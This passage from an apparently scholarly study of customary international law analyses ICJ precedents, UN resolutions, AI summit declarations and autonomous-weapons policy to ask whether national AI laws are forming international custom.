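The court first asked whether the convention had recorded a rule that already existed or was emerging. It noted that states joining the convention could opt out of the equidistance article but not the articles on the coastal state's basic rights. A state cannot opt out of custom at will, so this difference suggested that the negotiators regarded only the basic rights as custom. The drafting history supported this reading. The ILC had adopted equidistance hesitantly, largely on the advice of a committee of experts whose concerns were probably practical and cartographic.

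Could the convention have produced a new customary rule after 1958? The court was willing to accept a short period, but it required practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform", included the specially affected states and showed a general recognition of legal obligation. The parties had cited some 15 boundaries that followed equidistance, and the court gave several reasons for discounting them:

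- More than half of the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so they were presumably applying the treaty.
- The court found "not a shred of evidence" that the other states thought custom compelled them. Equidistance is a convenient method, and they could have chosen it for that reason.
- Almost all the boundaries ran between coasts that face each other. Germany's dispute was with neighbours on the same coast, where equidistance can produce much more lopsided results.

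The judges added that even many more examples from states outside the convention would not have proved opinio juris by themselves. Matching AI statutes are open to the same objections, because EU members apply the AI Act because EU law requires it, and other legislatures may have borrowed its text only for convenience.

Judge Tanaka dissented, arguing that courts could hardly ever prove a government's motives and should be ready to infer legal conviction from the practice itself. His view has merit, since governments seldom explain routine acts in legal terms. But the ILC followed the majority, although it accepts that one document, such as a court judgment, may be evidence of both the practice and its acceptance as law.

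### How the ICJ read ten immunity statutes

National legislation has had more influence on the law of state immunity, which limits when one country's courts may hear claims against another. Many states, including Germany and Italy, now deny immunity for commercial dealings while keeping it for acts of sovereign power. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the International Court of Justice cited national legislation, along with court decisions and official claims, as confirming that immunity is a legal right and not a courtesy.

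Italian courts had allowed victims of German wartime massacres and forced labour to sue Germany. Italy argued that custom no longer gave a state immunity when it caused death, injury or damage on another state's territory, even through its armed forces. Nine of the ten national immunity statutes the parties cited contained an exception for such harm. The judges nevertheless refused to infer a new exception in custom from the number of statutes.

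| Statutes | Exception for death, injury or damage on local territory | Acts of foreign armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Singapore | Yes | Outside the statute |
| Australia, Canada, Israel | Yes | Only visiting forces are outside the statute |
| Argentina, Japan, South Africa | Yes | No exclusion, but Japan's act preserves immunities under established international law |
| United States | Yes | No specific provision, but there is a broad carve-out for discretionary government functions |
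| Pakistan | No | No relevant exception to limit |

Italy set aside the British and Singaporean acts and relied on the other seven. The court replied that judges in those seven countries had never had to apply their statutes to foreign forces in an armed conflict. The exception had originated in cases about traffic accidents and other insurable risks. Its wording might cover a wartime massacre, but nobody had shown that these states intended it to.

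The court found the most relevant practice in national judgments on whether a state is immune for wartime acts. The highest courts in France, Slovenia and Poland had upheld Germany's immunity, as had lower courts in Belgium, Serbia and Brazil. Apart from Italy's own decisions, the only support for denying immunity came from a Greek ruling that other Greek authorities had rejected. In several of the judgments for Germany, the courts also stated that international law required immunity, so those judgments were evidence of opinio juris as well as practice.

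Italy also argued that a state loses its immunity when it commits grave crimes. It cited a 1996 American amendment that lifts immunity for acts such as torture, but only for countries the US government has designated as sponsors of terrorism. No other state had a similar law, and one powerful country's statute did not establish a general practice.

### Resolutions and the Nuclear Weapons opinion

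A General Assembly resolution cannot create custom by itself, so conclusion 12 is mainly about how to read one as evidence. The first consideration is the wording, since a text that declares existing law is stronger evidence of opinio juris than one that calls for a new rule. The size of the majority matters too, and the Commission thinks resolutions with negative votes or abstentions are unlikely to reflect custom. Even a unanimous declaration is not evidence of a customary rule if states' conduct is absent, inconsistent or different from what it declares.

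The leading example is the advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the International Court of Justice (1996) gave at the General Assembly's request. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some governments saw this as obedience to a rule. Others replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and that circumstances calling for such use had fortunately never arisen. Because states were so deeply divided over the reason for 50 years of non-use, the court could not find that it showed opinio juris.

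Opponents of nuclear weapons also relied on a long series of Assembly resolutions. The first, in 1961, called the use of these weapons a direct violation of the UN Charter and passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. Several later resolutions also drew substantial opposition. The court took the resolutions as a clear sign of deep concern, but not as proof that states accepted a prohibition as law.

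The resolutions' supporters reasonably argued that the Assembly had only applied existing humanitarian law to a new weapon, so votes against the resolutions could not undo rules that were already binding. The court instead took the Assembly's reliance on general principles as a sign that no specific ban existed, since the Assembly could otherwise have cited it. The Assembly's yearly requests for a convention banning nuclear weapons showed that many states wanted such a ban. But that "nascent opinio juris" conflicted with the policy of deterrence, to which a number of states still firmly adhered.

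The supporters did succeed on the more general point. The court held that the customary rules of humanitarian law apply to nuclear weapons and to future weapons, although most of the rules are older than nuclear weapons. A government that fails to prove a specific ban on a new weapon can therefore still argue that particular uses of it break the general rules.

### When a state objects

If many states oppose a rule, or if the specially affected ones do, there may be no general practice and so no rule for any state. If only a few object, the rule can still form, but they may be exempt as persistent objectors under conclusion 15.

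To qualify for the exemption, a state must object clearly and make its objection known to other governments, so an internal defence ministry memorandum is not enough. It must repeat the objection when silence would suggest a change of mind, though not on every occasion. It does not have to back the objection with action, but it must prove that it qualifies. The Commission left open how the exemption applies to peremptory norms, which are rules, such as the ban on torture, from which states may not depart.

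Both older cases touched on this point. In the fisheries case, the ICJ added that the ten-mile rule could not have bound Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed applying it to its coast. In the 1950 asylum case, it said that even if some Latin American states had shared the custom Colombia claimed, Peru had rejected it by declining to ratify the relevant treaties.

Colombia had argued for a regional custom. Under conclusion 16, such a rule binds only the states that have accepted it among themselves. The test is stricter than for general custom because every one of those states must have accepted the rule. Colombia could not meet this test. The practice was contradictory and seemed to owe a good deal to "convenience or simple political expediency". A group of states with similar AI laws might one day develop a regional custom, but it would create no duties for other states.

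### Objections to the method

Opinio juris seems to involve a contradiction. If states must already believe that a rule binds them, the first states to follow it are mistaken, and custom can arise only by error. In 1945, for example, the United States could hardly have thought it was following an established rule on the continental shelf.

One reply is that the ILC conclusions are a method for identifying rules at a given moment, not a theory of how they begin. By the time anyone applies the test, later states may have acted in the belief that the practice is law. The legal philosopher John Finnis offered another reply, in which states first judge that a common rule would be desirable and that a particular practice would be a suitable one, then come to believe that it binds them once enough states have adopted it. The ICJ's phrase "nascent opinio juris" fits his account.

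Other states' replies are better evidence for rights than for duties. When a state claims a right, the others can object or make the same claim, and either response is evidence. Most proposed rules on AI, however, are restraints. Other states have nothing to object to when a state merely restrains itself, so its restraint may never acquire a legal meaning unless somebody states one.

Another criticism is that whoever looks for state practice chooses which practice to count. *Large Language Models and International Law* (Deeks and Hollis, 2025) cites critics who complain that courts and scholars rely on deduction, presumption and political values instead of systematic evidence. One of them, Harlan Cohen, wrote that surveying some 200 states looks impractical, whereas lawyers once consulted only a handful of European and other "civilized" states. The ICJ's record gives the criticism some support.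 The court examined the 15 boundaries that the parties cited in a 1969 case and the ten statutes that the parties cited in a 2012 case.

Litigation partly guards against selective evidence, because each side has a reason to find the examples the other left out. An article or a campaign report has no opposing side, and the best substitute is to search deliberately for contrary practice and state which countries and languages the search covered. This will not remove bias, but it lets critics identify what is missing.

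A third debate concerns how quickly custom can form. In 1965 the lawyer Bin Cheng suggested that unanimous Assembly resolutions on outer space could create "instant" customary law, because states' shared conviction was enough without a history of practice. Michael Scharf later defended a more moderate theory of "Grotian moments", named after the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius. He argued that in periods of fundamental change, new technology or a great shock can make custom form unusually fast. His examples include the Nuremberg trials, the law of outer space and the Truman Proclamation.

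The Commission rejected instant custom, but Scharf's theory is easier to reconcile with its conclusions, which set no minimum period. Upheaval may give many states a reason to act at once, and so produce in a few years the practice that would normally take decades. That practice is still required, however. The continental shelf took 13 years to go from Truman's proclamation to the Geneva Convention, even though coastal states were eager to claim it. The theory is also much easier to apply in hindsight. People living through a technological upheaval cannot tell whether a burst of declarations will lead to a new rule, so the theory gives advocates of new AI rules little to rely on now.

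### Using language models to find custom

Deeks and Hollis tested whether AI could make the search for practice less selective. They asked ChatGPT, which had information up to July 2024, and Meta AI about possible customary rules and judged the answers against their own expertise as international lawyers. Some rules were well established, such as the ban on torture and the immunity of foreign states. Others were doubtful or wrong, including a ban on the death penalty and a territorial sea of 15 nautical miles. They also asked about the practice of particular countries, persistent objectors and the sources behind the answers.

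Both systems correctly recognised the ban on torture as custom and rejected the claims about the death penalty and the 15-mile sea. When the professors suggested treating the states that still execute people as persistent objectors, ChatGPT correctly replied that such widespread disagreement means there is no rule to object to. It also found state practice that a lawyer unfamiliar with the country might miss, such as Nigeria's 2017 Anti-Torture Act. The questioning took less than 40 minutes and produced more than 40 pages of material.

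The chatbots' sourcing was much worse. ChatGPT wrote that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea, then wrote, when questioned, that it had no evidence for this. It also listed ten Global South countries as supporters of a rule on when a state is responsible for the acts of private groups. Its only source was a report about violence against gay and transgender people in Africa, which contained nothing on those countries' legal views. Meta AI cited an ICJ opinion on the death penalty that does not exist and described the court's 1986 Nicaragua judgment as a US Supreme Court case from 2001.

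When asked how it worked, ChatGPT described the standard search for state practice and opinio juris, but in a separate conversation it explained that it predicts likely words from patterns in its training data. The difference matters because that data may contain many more claims about custom by scholars and campaigners than official statements by governments, so a system trained on it could report a popular claim as an established rule. Deeks and Hollis also warn that governments might publish material to influence the answers.

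This was an exploratory test of two systems, with no fixed set of questions and no error rates. The systems are also well behind those of late 2026, which can search for documents and read them before answering. The professors' advice, which has held up better, is to treat the model as a student researcher, whose finds are a useful starting point but need checking against the original documents.

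### A checklist for the worked cases

1. Write out the candidate rule in full, including whether it requires, permits or forbids the conduct.
2. List the states that have had occasion to apply it. Mark the specially affected ones, including those on the receiving end of the conduct.
3. Collect the known conduct of all the organs of each state, and look as hard for contrary examples as for supporting ones. Assess each state's conduct as a whole.
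4. Remove examples that concern a different situation. Give little weight to a law that might cover the situation but that nobody has ever applied to it.
5. Decide whether the remaining practice is widespread, representative and virtually uniform. Count a denial or an excuse as support for the rule, and an open rejection of it as contrary practice.
6. Ask why each state acted. If a treaty, a national statute, EU law or convenience explains the conduct, do not treat it as opinio juris without an official statement about custom.
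7. Check how other states reacted. Treat silence as acceptance only if they knew of the practice, had time to respond and had a reason to.
8. Read the relevant resolutions and declarations for their wording, votes and explanations, and compare them with what the same governments do.
9. Sort the objections. Broad opposition, or opposition from specially affected states, may prevent a rule from forming. A few objectors may be exempt if they meet the conditions of conclusion 15.
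10. Say whether the rule, in exactly that wording, is established, still forming or absent. If it is not established, check whether a narrower wording passes or a more general customary rule already covers the conduct.

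## Following national laws into UN resolutions and summit declarations

Governments often present a UN resolution or summit declaration as proof that the world has accepted their approach to AI, and sometimes they are partly right. To use such a text as evidence of customary international law, a lawyer has to find out how much of a national policy went into it, what other governments removed, and whether any government accepted what remained as law.

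### Four checks on a claim of influence

Tracing a national law into a UN resolution or summit declaration starts with comparing their wording. Nearly every document on AI mentions fairness and transparency, so shared themes are weak evidence of borrowing. A long or unusual phrase that appears in both texts is much better evidence, and a shared mistake is better still.

Dates show which text could have borrowed wording from the other. Draft dates matter more than adoption dates, because a statute or resolution may circulate for a year before adoption, so the text adopted later can easily be the original.

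Similar wording in a national law and a UN resolution or summit declaration only suggests a link between them, but officials and negotiating records can confirm it. Officials' statements call for some caution, because ministers like to announce that other countries have followed their lead.

The remaining check is for a common source. Two texts may resemble each other because both draw on an older UN document, a technical standard or a set of ethical guidelines. This check is easy to skip, and some plausible claims about AI texts fail it.

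Even a proven link between a national law and a UN resolution or summit declaration is not evidence of opinio juris. Drafters borrow wording because it is clear, or because another government has already agreed to it.

### How the OECD definition of an AI system moved

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI principles in May 2019. The principles defined an AI system as a machine that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives" and can influence real or virtual environments through its predictions, recommendations or decisions. The US Congress used almost the same definition in a statute that took effect in January 2021. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, describes the statute as closely aligned with the OECD text.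 The distinctive wording, the timing and the earlier US endorsement of the principles are strong evidence that the OECD text influenced the statute.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system covers one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", for explicit or implicit objectives, and that may adapt after deployment. None of these elements was in the OECD's 2019 definition, but all are in the revision that OECD members approved in November 2023. Cavello and colleagues' handbook lists the Act among the users of the 2019 version, but the wording shows that the final Act follows the revision.

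The OECD formally adopted its revision in May 2024, two months after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, so someone who knew only those dates would wrongly conclude that the OECD had copied the EU.

The evidence suggests that the EU and the OECD borrowed from each other's definitions of AI. In March 2023, the European Parliament's negotiators settled on a definition that Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* described as effectively the OECD's. The position the Parliament adopted that June already contained the phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", five months before OECD members approved them. The OECD said that replacing "real" with "physical" brought its text into line with other international processes, and it hoped for broad alignment with work in the EU and Japan. But the Parliament's drafters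 may themselves have seen early versions of the OECD revision.

The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, then used nearly the same definition in its 2024 AI convention. By that point the wording had appeared in an intergovernmental recommendation, national and EU legislation, and a treaty.

The definition is still not customary international law. It requires no conduct, so no state can break it. Governments adopted it because shared terms make it easier for laws to work together, much as North Sea states chose equidistance because it was a convenient way to draw a boundary.

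### The American resolution of March 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote. The United States had drafted the resolution, which came five months after President Biden's executive order on AI.

*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the resolution's title to the title of Biden's order. The wording alone would leave some doubt, because the G7 countries used the same three adjectives in principles for AI developers published on the same day as the order, 30 October 2023. An EU expert group had also been writing about "trustworthy AI" since 2019.

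Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* (2024) reported that American officials had confirmed that the resolution mirrored the order. One official told reporters that the administration had tried to extend the order's definitions of trustworthiness and reliability into an international document, according to FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*. The order had also directed the government to lead efforts towards an international framework.

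The final text of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) kept several American ideas. In it, governments encouraged testing before deployment, tools for identifying AI-made content, and "notice and explanation" for people affected by automated decisions. They also mentioned human alternatives to those decisions. "Notice and explanation" and human alternatives were both headings in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House paper. American officials named the executive order as their source, not the blueprint, so the link to the blueprint is inferred from wording and dates.

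The resolution omits the strictest part of the order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. It contains no reporting duties, and its testing provisions apply "where appropriate" and in line with each country's priorities. The American drafters also left out military AI. FedScoop quotes an official who called this "a purposeful choice" in the pursuit of consensus.

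Other governments added a great deal to the resolution. American officials spoke of thousands of edits and feedback from 120 countries. Much of the text is about helping poorer countries with infrastructure, training, finance and technology transfer, which Biden's order barely touched. The resolution also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. That passage resembles a 2021 recommendation by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, so it probably did not come from the United States.

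President Trump revoked the order ten months after the vote. The resolution remains in place, but as evidence of the American position it now shows only what one administration supported in 2024.

### China's initiative and the resolution of July 2024

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road investment programme. The initiative called for a people-centred approach, AI for good, respect for national sovereignty and a larger role for developing countries. It also opposed technological monopolies, exclusive blocs and unilateral coercive measures, by which China largely meant American restrictions on its access to chips. China's new domestic rules on generative AI prohibited content that might subvert the state.

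China then sponsored its own General Assembly resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*.

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) has wording that sounds like Xi's initiative but comes from other sources. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024), a report by the Chinese state news agency, highlighted "the principles of being human-centered" in the resolution. The word "human-centric" is in a passage on the life cycle of AI systems that the drafters copied almost word for word from the American resolution, including an ungrammatical clause.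 "People-centred" appears in a phrase about the information society that governments had agreed at a UN summit in Geneva in 2003. "AI for good" was already the name of an annual summit that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had run since 2017.

A clearer Chinese contribution is the call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, hinted at what this meant when he praised the American role in the negotiations and then criticised a proposed US Treasury rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The resolution left out the initiative's direct attacks on monopolies and coercive measures, as well as its language on sovereignty. It therefore reflects a softened form of China's foreign policy on AI but hardly any of its domestic AI law, and none of its content controls.

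At a conference in July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose 13 points cover subjects including computing infrastructure, data, safety and support for the UN's work. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The United States has also gathered supporters outside the UN. In June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

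### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientific experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that a European Union delegate was pleased with the consensus.

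This resolution draws little on national legislation. It creates institutions and imposes no rules on how states handle AI. The closest models are two international efforts, the UN's climate science panel and the scientific report that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Bletchley report, now co-chairs the UN's AI panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

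Domestic policy is clearer in how governments treated the new bodies. On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia also voted in favour.

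When requesting the vote, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation not to regulate or stifle a technology that would decide economic competition. This position matches the Trump administration's domestic policy. The delegate's legal argument concerns what the UN may do, not what international law requires of states that develop AI, so the United States could not later rely on it as a persistent objection to a rule on AI safety.

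Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but abstained because of a Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank, so counting the abstention as scepticism of AI governance would be a mistake.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Reports of the turnout vary, but the co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues note that governments ranked capacity-building first in consultations before the session, while most other participants ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

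EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three international lawyers, found explicit references to human rights law in the statements of the EU, Australia and Uruguay, but none in those of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Leaving human rights out of a short speech is not a denial that they apply. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and had spoken for it in the February debate, and Japan had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights the year before.

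The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

When Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it had no AI statute and had proposed in a white paper that existing regulators apply broad principles. The Bletchley Declaration suited that approach. Its signatories agreed to identify the risks of the most advanced AI and build "risk-based policies", while accepting that national approaches might differ. Twenty-eight states, including the United States and China, endorsed it along with the EU. American officials later named the declaration as one of the foundations of their UN resolution.

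At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU endorsed a leaders' declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, then backed a longer ministerial statement with more detail on severe risks. South Korea, the host, did not pass its own AI law until that December, so the law cannot have been the source of the summit texts, although the bills that preceded it may share ideas with them.

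France shifted the emphasis at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, open access and the environment. Inclusion and ecology had also been major themes of the report that the mathematician Cédric Villani wrote for the French government in 2018. But the resemblance is thematic, and by 2025 many governments talked about AI in these terms.

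The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement, for somewhat different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026. India has no AI statute and relies on voluntary guidance, and the summit's declaration likewise described its initiatives as voluntary. It stressed access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China. Michael Kratsios, who headed the American delegation, said at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration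 because the text required so little of signatories.

### The military track

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. The Declaration's national source is unusually clear. Ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 required military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses", to be tested across its life cycle, and to allow operators to deactivate it if it behaves unexpectedly. The Declaration repeats all three requirements, partly in the same words.

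A search for a common source supports the same conclusion. NATO adopted similar principles in 2021, but the American ones are older and came from recommendations by the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory committee of technology executives and academics. The Declaration had 54 backers by October 2024. It is openly non-binding, and *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* notes that the United States drafted and proposed it alone.

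The Netherlands started a separate series of meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with the first also held in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia. The second meeting, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific Blueprint for Action on subjects such as risk assessment and human involvement. Around 60 countries endorsed it, but China did not. The Dutch and South Korean governments then took the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on military AI that December.

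Support fell sharply at the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The United States, like China, did not endorse it. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their rivals remain unrestricted.

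The 2023 call to action and the Political Declaration had high support but were vague. CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) records the criticism that neither text defined "responsible" AI. It also discusses "norm signalling", in which a government endorses a norm to improve its reputation or get a seat in the discussions but changes nothing. Endorsing a vague text is therefore weak evidence of practice. It becomes useful evidence when a defence ministry then changes its directives, procurement rules or training to match.

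### Does domestic law predict who signs?

Governments do not seem to simply carry their domestic law into international texts. If they did, countries with binding AI rules should be the most willing to sign, and the record of three important states does not fit that pattern.

| Text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
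| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Declined | Declined | Endorsed |
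| REAIM outcome, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023 and has added to them since, yet it endorsed some of the declarations and not others. Britain, which never had a general AI statute, endorsed all but one of the texts. Statutes change too slowly to explain these patterns of endorsement.

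A change of government is a better explanation. The United States endorsed every text in the table that opened before January 2025 and, of the later ones, only the New Delhi declaration. But the change of government explains only the American column. Britain changed government in July 2024 and kept signing, except in Paris.

Whether states endorse a text seems to depend most on its content. All three states endorsed New Delhi's general and voluntary wording. As the military texts became more specific, China, and later the United States, stopped endorsing them. India also fits this pattern. It hosted the New Delhi summit but did not endorse the military texts of 2023 or 2024. Civilian AI laws would be poor predictors of support for the military texts anyway, since many of them exclude defence.

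Three states and eight texts are too few for a statistical test, and timing, diplomatic relations and the host also affect signatures. The comparison is still enough to show that a country's international position cannot be reliably inferred from its AI statute.

### Ethics, domestic law and the Council of Europe convention

In a 2022 chapter, Thomas Burri questions whether international texts matter much. Lawyers usually picture states agreeing on a rule and then putting it into national law. Burri argues that AI norms instead began as ethical principles, which engineers' associations, researchers, companies and campaigners wrote from about 2015 onwards, and that these passed into domestic law without states first agreeing on them internationally.

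Burri's main example is the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Its requirements on biased data, transparency and robustness match concerns in the earlier ethical documents. The 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, written by an expert group the Commission appointed, are a documented link between those documents and the proposal. But Burri could not trace the proposal's detailed risk management procedures to ethical principles, which are rarely about procedure. He predicted that by the time governments tried to write a treaty, their legislatures would have settled the matter, and a treaty could only repeat a consensus formed elsewhere.

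This argument also makes customary international law harder to prove, because states could have passed similar AI laws by following shared ethical guidelines, without any sense of legal obligation.

The Council of Europe convention is the best counter-example. The organisation adopted it on 17 May 2024, four days before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. It was the first binding international treaty on AI, and it requires parties to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, stresses the intergovernmental preparation, in which a Council of Europe committee held consultations and drew up possible elements of a legal framework before negotiators wrote the treaty. International institutions took an active part in that process and in the history of the OECD definition.

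Burri's prediction still holds in part. The EU wanted the convention to be compatible with its AI Act, while the United States pressed for a convention limited to public bodies. Under the compromise, each party must address risks from private companies, but may either apply the convention's duties to them or take other measures. Both sides kept their domestic approaches, but they did not agree on a common rule.

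The convention also excludes matters of national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations. As in the AI Act, these exclusions leave the general law unchanged.

The EU, the United States, Britain and Israel signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, along with six smaller European states. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. Signing a treaty like this one usually does not bind a state until it ratifies, and the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. No signatory ratified it in the first year. As evidence of custom, the convention is a careful statement of what a fairly small group of governments was willing to accept, and it has led to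 little state practice so far.

### Reading voluntary texts for legal conviction

Most of these documents are voluntary, and several state this explicitly, so they usually aren't evidence that governments accepted a new legal duty. They may still restate obligations that their supporters already have, and the verbs used help distinguish those obligations from voluntary commitments.

Governments "encourage" testing, risk management and domestic regulation in the American resolution of 2024, and attach qualifications to each. If they had believed that custom already obliged every state to regulate AI, they would hardly have encouraged regulation "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. The resolution is evidence against the broad duty to regulate that Druzin and colleagues defend. It fits the permissive rule much better, since governments refer to their "distinct national regulatory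 and governance approaches" without suggesting that any of them needs justification.

The language on human rights is firmer. The American resolution states that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and the Chinese resolution also stresses the need to respect human rights and international law. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Together they are good evidence for a modest candidate rule that a state's existing human rights obligations apply when it uses AI. They do not show agreement on what those obligations require in particular uses, such as facial recognition. Adoption without a vote also hides individual positions, because a government with doubts may have stayed quiet to avoid a dispute.

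Explanations of vote can show those positions. In August 2025 Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, supported the panel and Dialogue but warned that the group's flexibility in the talks did not mean it had given up its core priorities, especially capacity-building. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, welcomed the panel's scientific independence. Neither claimed that international law required states to support these bodies or to regulate AI in any particular way. Delegates have mostly explained their votes on civilian AI in terms of policy, money and the UN's role, while those voting on autonomous weapons argue far more about what the law already requires.

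## Worked case: human control over autonomous weapons

Diplomats and campaigners often speak of a rule that humans must keep control over autonomous weapon systems. That phrase covers at least four candidate rules, which would forbid very different weapons:

- Approval rule: a human must approve each attack before the weapon carries it out.
- Supervision rule: humans must be able to watch the weapon while it operates and to stop it.
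- Ban on uncontrollable weapons: no state may use a weapon that attacks people entirely outside human control.
- Judgement rule: no state may use an autonomous weapon system unless the people who plan or order the attack can make the judgements that IHL requires about targets, civilian harm and precautions.

By definition, autonomous weapon systems engage targets without further human intervention, so the approval rule would ban all of them. The judgement rule would let a commander launch one and leave it alone, as long as the commander knew enough about the weapon and the area to judge beforehand what it was likely to hit.

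### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a looser standard than human control, which readers often take it to promise. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an explanation by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. On Sayler's reading, a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

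*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published on the blog of the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, gives the directive a more demanding reading. Under this reading, commanders and operators must be able to understand a weapon's functions, intervene in them and override them when necessary. That would make the directive practice in favour of the supervision rule, whereas on Sayler's reading it supports only the judgement rule. Sayler's reading is closer to the directive's wording and to what American diplomats have argued in Geneva.

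In March 2025 and March 2026 the American delegation told the GGE that existing IHL does not require a fixed standard of human control. At the 2026 session it rejected the term "human control" in the draft text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Its reasons have changed little for years. It holds that IHL already requires human judgement in distinguishing targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions, and that a fixed standard would handicap American forces against enemies who ignored it. It also argues that commanders, operators and legal reviewers remain accountable whatever the weapon does. On this view, the right amount of human input depends on the situation. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less than a loitering munition that circles over a crowded city until it finds a target.

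The Pentagon's standard is an unusually clear case of a national instrument shaping a CCW position, since American diplomats have defended it against every stricter standard. The United States has also stated a legal view, which most national AI laws lack. It accepts that IHL requires human judgement but denies that IHL requires human control.

The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before forces use it in operations. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an "urgent military need". In the 1960 case, India's power to refuse passage to Portugal's troops counted against Portugal's claim to a legal right. The waiver similarly suggests that the Pentagon regards the review as its own policy rather than a legal obligation. Commanders remain bound by IHL even when the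 review is waived.

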